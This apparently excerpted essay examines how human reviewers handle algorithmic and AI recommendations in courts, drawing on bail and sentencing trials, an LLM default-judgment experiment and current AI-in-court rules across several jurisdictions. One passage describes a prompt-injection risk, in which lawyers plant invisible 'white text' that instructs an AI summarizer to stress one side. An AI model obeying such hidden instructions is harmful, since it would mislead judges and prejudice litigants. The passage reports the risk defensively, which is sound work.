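For AI-assisted courts, the Harris County files support letting humans override the machine when it lacks a relevant fact. A magistrate who rejected a risk score could name the missing fact, and somebody could later check it and add it to the data. This kind of override would help the man who missed court because he was locked up elsewhere, but it would not have helped the rescuers in Syracuse, who would still have been guilty if the court had known every relevant fact.

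## Do people who review a machine's decisions correct the right ones?

A court that lets people override a machine relies on them to do so when they have a good reason and to leave sound results alone. Researchers have tested this mainly with bail and sentencing judges who see a risk score before they decide.

Most of these studies count a decision as correct if it fits what the defendant later does, such as returning to court or committing another offence. They don't measure whether the result was just. They can still show how often people reject a machine's advice, and whether the people who reject it have information the machine lacks.

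### The Wisconsin trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin and a research group at Harvard Law School ran the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or must deposit cash. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, rates the person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses age and criminal record but not race or sex. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

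A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff printed the scores and the recommendation for the judge only if the number was even. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared judges' decisions with AI recommendations in 1,891 cases, including cases where the judge never saw the recommendation.

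| Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the score removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. When judges saw the score and departed from it, they favoured the defendant more than two-thirds of the time. They rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond.

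Researchers cannot easily tell whether these departures were right, because when a judge demands cash from someone, nobody learns whether a signature would have been enough. Random assignment helps because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers can count how many of those people the judges released on a signature in each group. If the judges who saw the score released fewer of them, they must have demanded cash from correspondingly more. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates, though not the exact rate for either group.

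Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated that following the recommendation every time would have led to more mistakes than the judges made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. An LLM deciding alone would also have done worse than the judges. Many of the decisions in which judges were more lenient than the recommendation were probably sensible corrections of a harsh formula.

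An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), reported only suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58 per cent when the judge did not. New crimes followed in 28 per cent of all cases with the score and 27 per cent of those without it, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and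 measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones. They also think bail itself made little difference, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. If so, even a perfect reviewer could hardly have improved the outcomes they measured.

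### Better and worse reviewers

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reached a less favourable conclusion about human reviewers in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 54 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to detain someone and 12 per cent of its recommendations to release.

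Those rates are close to Wisconsin's, but they affected defendants differently. The algorithm in this city recommended detention in only about 16 per cent of cases, so judges had far more chances to override it harshly than leniently. As a result, harsh overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that overriding the algorithm just because she preferred to release more people would not count as a mistake. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been detained, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the records of more lenient judges, relying on the court's near-random assignment of cases.

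On this measure, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other tenth, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from facts that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also worried too much about out-of-state addresses, which predict little. Having the extra facts was not enough to make a judge's overrides better, since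 all the judges had the same kind of report on each defendant.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best reviewers and let only them override the machine. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise their backgrounds, politics and experience were similar to those of the other judges.

The quality of the algorithm may explain part of the contrast with Wisconsin, since reviewers have less room to improve on a tool that is already accurate. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it with them, and the tool predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated models did.

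### When mercy counts as a mistake

Sentencing judges have wider aims than bail judges because they also consider what an offender deserves. In Virginia, judges in felony cases received a risk assessment meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the assessment changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested that they had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac reported in an earlier version of the paper that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

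If the Virginia judges had followed every recommendation, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Young people reoffend more often, so their age raises their risk scores, but the judges apparently treated youth as a reason for leniency. Their other departures from the recommendations were harder to defend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that the judges departed in ways that lengthened Black offenders' sentences.

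A study that scores predictions would count leniency towards a nineteen-year-old as a mistake if he reoffended, even if the judge had expected him to reoffend and thought he deserved less punishment than a man of forty. The bail studies have a similar problem. The law in the mid-Atlantic city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a mother out of pity would appear to have misjudged that risk if the mother then missed court.

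Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that judges may do worse than the algorithm because they have aims outside the law, rather than because they predict badly. They doubt this explains their results, because the results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. This is a reasonable answer about bail, but the study does not measure how often reviewers correct lawful but unjust results.

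### Deference, reasons and blame

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and they find little sign that judges rely on them too much. They say that Wisconsin judges who saw the score followed it 70 per cent of the time, but the correct figure is 75.5 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is how often the decisions of judges who did not see the score matched it. The paper's conclusion holds with either figure.

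Evidence from outside the courts is less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People corrected the wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

The two findings may be compatible. A bail judge can reject a score by choosing the other kind of bond, which takes no extra work. An arbitrator who rejects an LLM's draft award has to write new reasons, probably within a few days. The review in *Man and Machine* covers risk scores but not LLM drafting, so its reassuring conclusion may not extend to drafts.

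Advice can also change a judge's decisions without providing new information. In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants whose risk level was low or moderate. Judges could already learn the risk level by phone from a court officer, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of the advice itself.

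The state's checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, and the recommendation applied to anyone with fewer than 14. People with 13 and 14 points were almost equally risky. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient with people just below the cutoff than with those just above it, partly because those above it were labelled "high risk". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points was a rise of about 40 per cent in lenient decisions. Some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law made them consider it, so Albright puts the effect of the advice at 30 to 40 per cent.

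Judges who followed the recommendation did not have to explain themselves. Those who wanted to set money bail anyway had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. Albright thinks a recommendation to release worked by letting judges share the blame with the legislature if the release went wrong. Everybody can see the mistake when a released person commits a crime, but a person jailed unnecessarily has no chance to prove they would have behaved.

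Even so, judges rejected the advice about half the time. Before the law, they were lenient to 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points. Because the state only recommended leniency, every rejection meant harsher treatment for the defendant than the state had advised.

Blame can also push judges towards a machine's harsh recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. In the earlier study, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

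A person reviewing a lawful but unjust result would face more pressure to let it stand than a bail judge reviewing a risk score. The judge can reject the score by saying that she read the risk differently. A reviewer who spares a mother who stole insulin has to admit departing from the law even though the machine applied it correctly. If the mother steals again, the reviewer takes the blame alone.

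Jurors' legal protections spare them most of this pressure. A court could partly protect other reviewers by changing which decisions they have to explain. It could require reasons for confirming a penalty as well as for cancelling one, or it could copy Kentucky, which in effect made judges explain themselves only when they were harsher than the advice.

### Four minutes a case

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County decide whether to grant default judgment in as many as 30,000 debt cases a year. A default judgment lets a creditor win because the debtor never responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases that creditors had won by default. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should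 have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In one part of their sample, the court had granted all 92 requests, including six with defects that serious.

The researchers built an LLM assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the evidence from the case file. They trained 66 law students and randomly gave some access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

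| Students' decisions on the most serious defects | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases rejected | 73% | 82% |
| Sound cases wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |

Students with the assistant also took about a quarter less time on each requirement. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a seriously defective case, so the improvement in the first row is a single extra rejection. The second row is more convincing because it is based on 193 reviews.

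Some students accepted the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but the students who used it caught most of its mistakes. The quotations probably helped, since anyone can check a date against the original page in a few seconds. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court's staff, which may be why even the unaided group rejected far more defective cases than the court had.

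There is little other evidence on how well people review an LLM's work in court. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges, some of whom received an assistant called JudgeGPT. Targeted training made judges more likely to use it, but that does not show whether they corrected what it wrote. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that two judges in the United States have acknowledged that staff used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. The judges apparently missed those errors in their own review.

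The Los Angeles assistant checks only for legal defects. Suppose a woman borrowed at a ruinous interest rate to pay for her husband's cancer treatment and was in hospital herself when the creditor's claim arrived. If the creditor's papers were in order, the assistant would mark every requirement as satisfied. A reviewer who sees a completed checklist might have less reason to ask about her circumstances than one who had to read the file.

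### When review pays

If unjust results are rare, even a fairly careful reviewer may spoil more results than she corrects. Let *p* be the share of results that are unjust, *s* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of just results that she wrongly overrides. Let *B* be the value of correcting an unjust result and *C* the cost of spoiling a just one. Review pays when

*p* · *s* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C*

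The left side is the average gain from reviewing a case, and the right side is the average loss.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities for lawful but unjust results. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases, and 30 of the results are unjust and 970 are just. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the unjust results fixes 18 of them. If she also overrides 5 per cent of the just ones, she spoils 48.5. Nearly three in four of her overrides are then mistakes, even though she leaves 95 per cent of the just results alone. Her review does more good than harm only if *B*, the benefit of correcting an unjust result, is more than about 2.7 times *C*, the harm of overriding a just one.

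Many people would accept that. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied the same ratio to unjust punishments would be happy with this reviewer. A formalist, who cares more about equal treatment, would put *C* higher. The harm of wrongly sparing someone also depends on the crime, and is much less for a shoplifter than for the men who killed Emmett Till.

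The result depends heavily on how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of case apart. If she overrode decisions at random, *s* and *f* would be equal, and *B* would have to be more than 32 times *C*. This is worrying because many of the mid-Atlantic judges chose their overrides no better than chance, though they were predicting misconduct and might be better at recognising injustice.

Frequent overrides are also a bad sign if injustice is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 results are unjust, and a reviewer overrides 24.5 per cent of the total, as the Wisconsin judges did. Even if she corrected all 30 unjust results, she would spoil 215 just ones. This doesn't show that the Wisconsin judges overrode too often, because a crude bail formula can easily be wrong much more than 3 per cent of the time.

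Reducing wrong overrides can help more than catching additional injustices, as the Los Angeles experiment shows for legal errors. If 4 per cent of 1,000 cases had serious defects, students without the assistant would catch about 29 of them and wrongly reject 173 sound cases, so *B* would have to be 5.9 times *C* for review to be worthwhile. With the assistant, they would catch about 33 and wrongly reject 86, and the required ratio would fall to 2.6. Almost all of the improvement comes from fewer wrong rejections. A wrong rejection probably delays a debt buyer, whereas a wrong judgment can take part of a debtor's wages, so review may well have done more good than harm even without the assistant.

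### Screening cases for injustice

In the example with 1,000 cases, most of the harm comes from having a fallible reviewer look at so many results that were already just. A court could reduce that harm by having a machine choose 100 cases for her to review. In the table, the reviewer is the same and only the cases she sees change.

| Cases reviewed | Unjust results corrected | Just results spoiled | Unjust results left in place | Review pays if *B* exceeds |
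|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 18 | 48.5 | 12 | 2.7 × *C* |
| 100, including all 30 unjust results | 18 | 3.5 | 12 | 0.2 × *C* |
| 100, including 15 of the 30 | 9 | 4.25 | 21 | 0.5 × *C* |
| 100 chosen at random | 1.8 | 4.85 | 28.2 | 2.7 × *C* |

A perfect screen lets the reviewer correct just as many injustices while wrongly changing far fewer sound results. It would also give her more time for each case. Reviewing 1,000 cases for four minutes each takes about 67 hours, enough to give 40 minutes to each of 100 cases. Longer review might raise *s* and lower *f*, but the table does not include this possible effect.

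A screen that finds only half of the unjust results still makes each hour of review more productive, but it leaves 21 people with unjust results instead of 12. A better reviewer could not help 15 of those 21, because their cases never reach her.

In the last row, the machine cannot recognise injustice at all, so its selection is no better than random and the required ratio returns to 2.7. The court saves time but corrects fewer than two injustices in 30. A machine that selected unusual rulings could do worse, because it might pick the merciful ones. If it did, the reviewer would correct no injustices and would spoil about five sound decisions.

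A screen for decisions that break a judge's usual pattern has a similar weakness. It would help find the kind of bad or missing data that Manchanda and colleagues found in Harris County, but it would not flag decisions in which a judge applies an unjust law in the usual way.

The models that followed the law most strictly in Posner and Saran's experiments would be poor at screening for injustice if a court asked them only whether each result was legally correct. They would flag legal errors but approve every unjust result that was lawful.

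An AI that screens cases only has to notice a possible injustice. The chatbots that Pattison and colleagues tested often discussed what was wrong with a rule but still declined to help anyone get around it, so they could be useful for screening even though they might make bad jurors. But the flaws in those rules were obvious, and a court would most need help with flaws that people overlook.

The people affected could also do some of the screening by asking for review. They know facts that aren't in any file, but many people with just results would ask too. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 asked, including 27 of the 30 with unjust results. The reviewer would correct about 16 unjust results and spoil about 24 just ones, so *B* would have to be about 1.5 times *C*. That ratio is higher than it would be with a good machine screen, but much lower than with a useless one.

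A court would also need to check for unjust results that its screen missed, which it could do by sending the reviewer a random sample of the cases the screen passed over. In the third row of the table, 15 of those 900 cases are unjust, so a sample of 100 would contain one or two, and the reviewer would correct one on average. She would also wrongly override about five just results in that sample, so the court could easily mistake her one valid correction for another error.

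## Do current laws and court rules protect a power to override?

A reviewer who recognises an unjust result can correct it only if she has the authority. Courts and governments have issued many rules on AI since 2023, and three questions help show how far each rule protects that authority: whether a person must make the decision, whether that person may reject the AI system's output, and whether that person may also depart from the law when the law itself makes the result unjust.

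The answer to the first two questions is nearly always yes. The new rules offer little guidance on departing from the law, so the power to do that depends mostly on older laws unrelated to AI.

| Place | Must a person decide? | May they reject the AI's output? | May they depart from the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes | Jurors can acquit; judges can only reduce the punishment |
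| India (draft rules) | Yes | Yes | Only the Supreme Court, within limits |
| California | Yes | Yes | Jurors can acquit; judges can dismiss a prosecution |
| European Union | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | National law settles this |
| China | Yes | Yes, but some departures from similar cases need an explanation | Judges can go below a minimum sentence if the top court approves |

### A person has to decide

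Under the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which England's Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published on 9 October 2026, AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of the evidence or discretion. Judges must review, verify and approve every output they use and remain fully accountable for it, as Rose reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026). So far, judges have tested AI on tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies.

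In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would also test AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, where juries hear the more serious criminal charges. Scottish Legal News reports that the assistants will analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial. The ministry said that AI would play no role in judicial decisions.

That promise depends on a narrow idea of what a decision is. Suppose the judge hearing the case of the mother who took the insulin has read an AI summary of her file. The summary covers the camera footage and her admission, but leaves out that her son's supply would have run out that night, because this is no defence to theft. The judge could check every sentence against the file and find no mistake. A duty to verify AI output is therefore much less useful for catching omissions than for catching errors.

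India's draft rules are more detailed. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would give judges exclusive authority over "matters of law, fact and justice". No judgment could rest solely on AI output, and no AI system could decide a case or pass sentence without a judge's independent evaluation. Officials who made harmful decisions could not excuse them by saying that the AI had made something up (a "hallucination") or that its workings were hard to understand.

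The draft would also ban risk scores for any purpose, including bail. An Indian court could not run the Wisconsin trial, because no judge could receive the score. The duty to check AI output is weaker, because the responsible official could skip the check by recording reasons in writing. The provision does not specify which reasons are good enough, so a court might decide that a large backlog is sufficient.

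The Supreme Court published the draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. If they are adopted, each High Court's chief justice would decide when they take effect there. Indian courts have begun using AI before the rules take effect. Jagran reports that the Kerala High Court requires courts in its state to use an AI tool to record witness statements. The government told parliament in July that a legal research assistant for judges was in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026).

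Courts in North America have taken much the same position. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) opens its guidelines with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. In New York, a senior judge introduced the state courts' policy by saying that AI "is not designed to replace human judgment, discretion, or decision-making" (Law360, *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*).

### Checking that a person really decided

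Two of California's largest courts, in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, are testing an AI tool made by a company called Learned Hand. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the tool drafts orders and writes research memos, and that Los Angeles began its pilot in February. With such a tool, it matters whether a judge considers a draft carefully or signs it unread, but the two look the same from outside her office.

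Judges have used the tool mainly in civil cases and in probate cases, which include disputes over wills. But according to HSJ Chronicle's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, contracts and emails show that the courts have also discussed or authorised testing in criminal and family cases. Riverside's agreement with the company is worth only $10,000, so the experiment is still small.

People may never find out that the tool was used in their cases. Since September 2025, a rule of the Judicial Council of California (2025) has required courts' AI policies to mandate a label on works for the public, but only if they consist entirely of AI output, so editing one sentence would be enough to avoid it. A separate standard for judges' work on cases asks them to "consider whether to disclose" their use of AI. According to ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial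 council says*, judges also determine for themselves which tasks count as deciding cases.

A litigant who suspects that a judge let AI decide a case will find it hard to sue the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man accused a Nevada state judge of leaving her ruling entirely to AI. He argued that an order made without human judgment was not a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits should not apply. US District Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, judges lose immunity only if they completely lack jurisdiction or the act was not judicial, and ruling on a pending case is plainly judicial. Navarro did not determine whether the state judge had used AI, or whether the law allows it.

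The ruling makes sense as a decision about immunity. If litigants could sue a judge just by alleging AI use, many losing parties would do so, and the same immunity protects judges who show unpopular mercy. But the ruling gives the English statement's phrase "fully accountable" a limited meaning in the United States. The litigant's main remedy is an appeal, and appeal judges look for legal errors, so a machine-written order that was legally correct would probably stand.

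Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive on the police and criminal courts contains a similar ban with a similar exception.

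In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for courts to get around the word "solely" by having someone approve each decision at a glance. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A draft judgment that judges nearly always signed might count as an automated decision for the same reason. The Wisconsin bail score probably would not, because judges who saw the score departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

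### Rejecting the AI's output

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides the most explicit power to override. The Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. Systems used by arbitrators can also be high-risk, but software for office work, such as removing names from judgments, is not.

Article 14 requires developers to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A judge could therefore insist on software whose output she can disregard. These articles would not protect her if a superior questioned why she did so often, and they give her no new ground for departing from the law.

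The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems like these, partly because the technical standards were late. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply if they use a system that was on the market before the duties began. Crootof warned that courts find it hard to change software once they have installed it, and this grace period could leave years for systems to become entrenched before they have to comply.

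Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows a score that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity, so the ban is much narrower than India's.

The European and Indian rules would also differ in how they treat software that finds decisions worth a second look. India's draft forbids courts to use AI to predict the outcome of disputes. That would probably rule out the system that Laqueur and Copus proposed, which estimates how likely a court is to rule in someone's favour. The AI Act can exempt software from the high-risk class if it only detects departures from earlier decisions and a person reviews what it finds, unless the software profiles individuals. India's ban would prevent courts from using such predictions to flag a judge's merciful decisions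 as anomalies, but it would also deny them a way to find people who drew an unusually harsh judge.

A right to reject a draft doesn't help if reading the draft has already settled the judge's view. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that AI-written tentative rulings could sway judges before they have done their own analysis, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Klapper, who runs Learned Hand, answers that judges can trace each point to its source. The Los Angeles debt experiment suggests that tracing sources works well for legal defects. It would do less to address Hochman's concern, because a judge could confirm that every source is accurate without ever asking herself what outcome the case deserved.

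Hidden instructions are another risk. England's guidance for judges, updated in October 2025, warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*. A lawyer could use it to tell an AI system to stress one side's case when summarizing a document, and a judge who read only the summary would not know why it favored that side.

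### China's rules on similar cases

Formally, Chinese judges are as free to reject AI results as English judges are. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court declared that AI may never replace a judge, however advanced it becomes, and that its results are for reference only. Users may also stop using a tool at any time.

Other rules put pressure on judges to conform to earlier decisions. Since July 2020, judges have had to search for similar cases in some circumstances, such as when no clear rule covers the dispute. If a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judges must state in their reasons whether they followed it and why. If the Supreme People's Court's own judges plan to depart from its earlier decisions in similar cases, they must take the question to a meeting of judges and then to the adjudication committee, a group of senior judges that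 settles difficult cases. Courts in Jiangsu province have also used software that warns a judge when a proposed result is inconsistent with the results of similar cases.

Kahneman and his co-authors would like much of this. Judges can still depart from the usual result, but they must explain why, which should discourage departures that come from mood or favouritism. But the burden falls only on judges who depart. If most judges convict mothers who steal insulin, a judge who does the same has little to explain, while one who wants to spare a mother must justify it to colleagues. Kentucky's bail judges could satisfy a similar duty with two words. A Chinese judge may have to persuade a committee, and some will decide that sparing one defendant isn't worth the effort.

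### Departing from the law itself

India's draft gives judges rather than machines the final say on law, fact and "justice", but it doesn't free a trial judge from a statute. India also has no criminal juries. The power closest to an override belongs to the Supreme Court, which may make any order necessary for "complete justice" under Article 142 of the constitution. The court has held that it may not use this power to replace the statutes that apply to a case, but it has stretched that limit. In 2023 it confirmed that it can grant a divorce because a marriage has broken down irretrievably, which is not a ground for divorce under Hindu marriage law.

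Some American states give trial judges a similar power. Under section 1385 of California's penal code, a judge may dismiss a prosecution "in furtherance of justice" but must state the reasons on the record. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court ruled that this section also lets judges disregard a previous conviction that would trigger a much longer sentence. New York's judges can dismiss a charge that has no legal flaw if a compelling circumstance shows that a conviction would be unjust. As in California, they can use this power only to help the defendant.

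In China, a court can go below the minimum sentence in special circumstances if the Supreme People's Court approves. The best-known example is Xu Ting, who in 2006 found a faulty cash machine in Guangzhou that charged his account one yuan for every thousand he withdrew. He took about 175,000 yuan, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for stealing from a financial institution. After a public outcry, the court retried him and reduced the sentence to five years, with the top court's approval. He was still convicted of theft, and he probably owed the shorter sentence to publicity that most defendants never get.

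English judges have less discretion and can't dismiss a charge on the grounds that the law behind it is unjust. For many offences, they can convict someone and then order an absolute discharge, which imposes no punishment but leaves the conviction in place.

Unlike nullification, all these powers are written down. GPT-5 followed the law in every decision in Posner and Saran's experiment, and a model that follows legal texts so closely should not overlook section 1385. Developers could program a drafting tool to list, in every criminal case, the lawful ways for the judge to avoid an unjust result. Few courts allow anyone to remind jurors of their power to nullify. However, the written powers belong to officials whom the state appoints or pays, and most of these powers depend on reasons that a higher court can reject.

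### What the American right to a jury secures

The strongest legal protection for a human override is the right to a jury trial. The Sixth Amendment entitles people accused of crimes to an impartial jury from the state and district where the crime took place. The US Supreme Court extended this right to state courts in Duncan v. Louisiana in 1968, describing the jury as protection against overzealous prosecutors and biased judges. In 2020 it ruled that state juries, like federal ones, must be unanimous to convict. Jurors must also find any fact that raises the maximum sentence, apart from an earlier conviction.

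No court appears to have decided whether an AI system could serve as a juror, but it would be hard to argue that one could. An AI system does not come from any district, and a juror supplied by the government would defeat the purpose the court gave for juries in Duncan. A legislature that wanted AI juries would probably need either a constitutional amendment or each defendant's consent. Defendants can already give up a jury, though in federal court the prosecutor and the judge must agree.

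The Constitution protects the conditions in which nullification happens, even though the Supreme Court held in Sparf that jurors have no right to disregard the law. This protection is strong, but it doesn't cover bail hearings, most sentencing decisions, juvenile courts, or asylum and benefit claims, where courts and agencies might be most tempted to automate.

The right to a jury trial doesn't cover petty offences either, generally those with a maximum sentence of six months or less. Officials can use that limit to avoid juries without replacing anyone with AI. In Washington, D.C., for example, simple assault carries at most 180 days in jail, so a prosecutor who expects trouble from jurors can often charge that offence and have a judge decide the case alone. The defendant then faces a lower maximum sentence but has no jury that could acquit on grounds of conscience.

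### Fewer jury trials in England

England has no constitutional right of this kind, and Parliament can restrict jury trial by ordinary statute. Magistrates already deal with more than nine in ten criminal cases without a jury. In December 2025, with nearly 80,000 cases waiting in the Crown Court, the government announced plans for a judge sitting alone to try many cases in which the likely sentence is three years or less. Defendants would also lose their right to insist on a jury for offences that either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can hear. Ministers introduced a bill in the House of Commons in early 2026.

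Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge whose review led to the plan, had recommended that two magistrates sit with the judge. That would have kept lay people involved, although they too would have had to follow the law. The government preferred a single judge. Juries would still try the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape.

The change would affect nullification out of proportion to the number of cases. English jurors are most likely to be asked for a verdict of conscience in protest trials, and people who break windows for a cause generally receive less than three years. A judge trying them alone would lack the jurors' secrecy and would have to explain the verdict. If she believed the law was unjust but the evidence was plain, her only honest option would be to convict and pass a light sentence.

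The plan's defenders can argue that long delays are also unjust, since defendants may wait years to clear their names and victims may give up. That is a serious argument, and the plan would probably prevent few acquittals. But ministers also hope that AI assistants will reduce the backlog. If both changes go ahead, a judge sitting without a jury could read an AI summary of a protester's case before deciding whether she is guilty.
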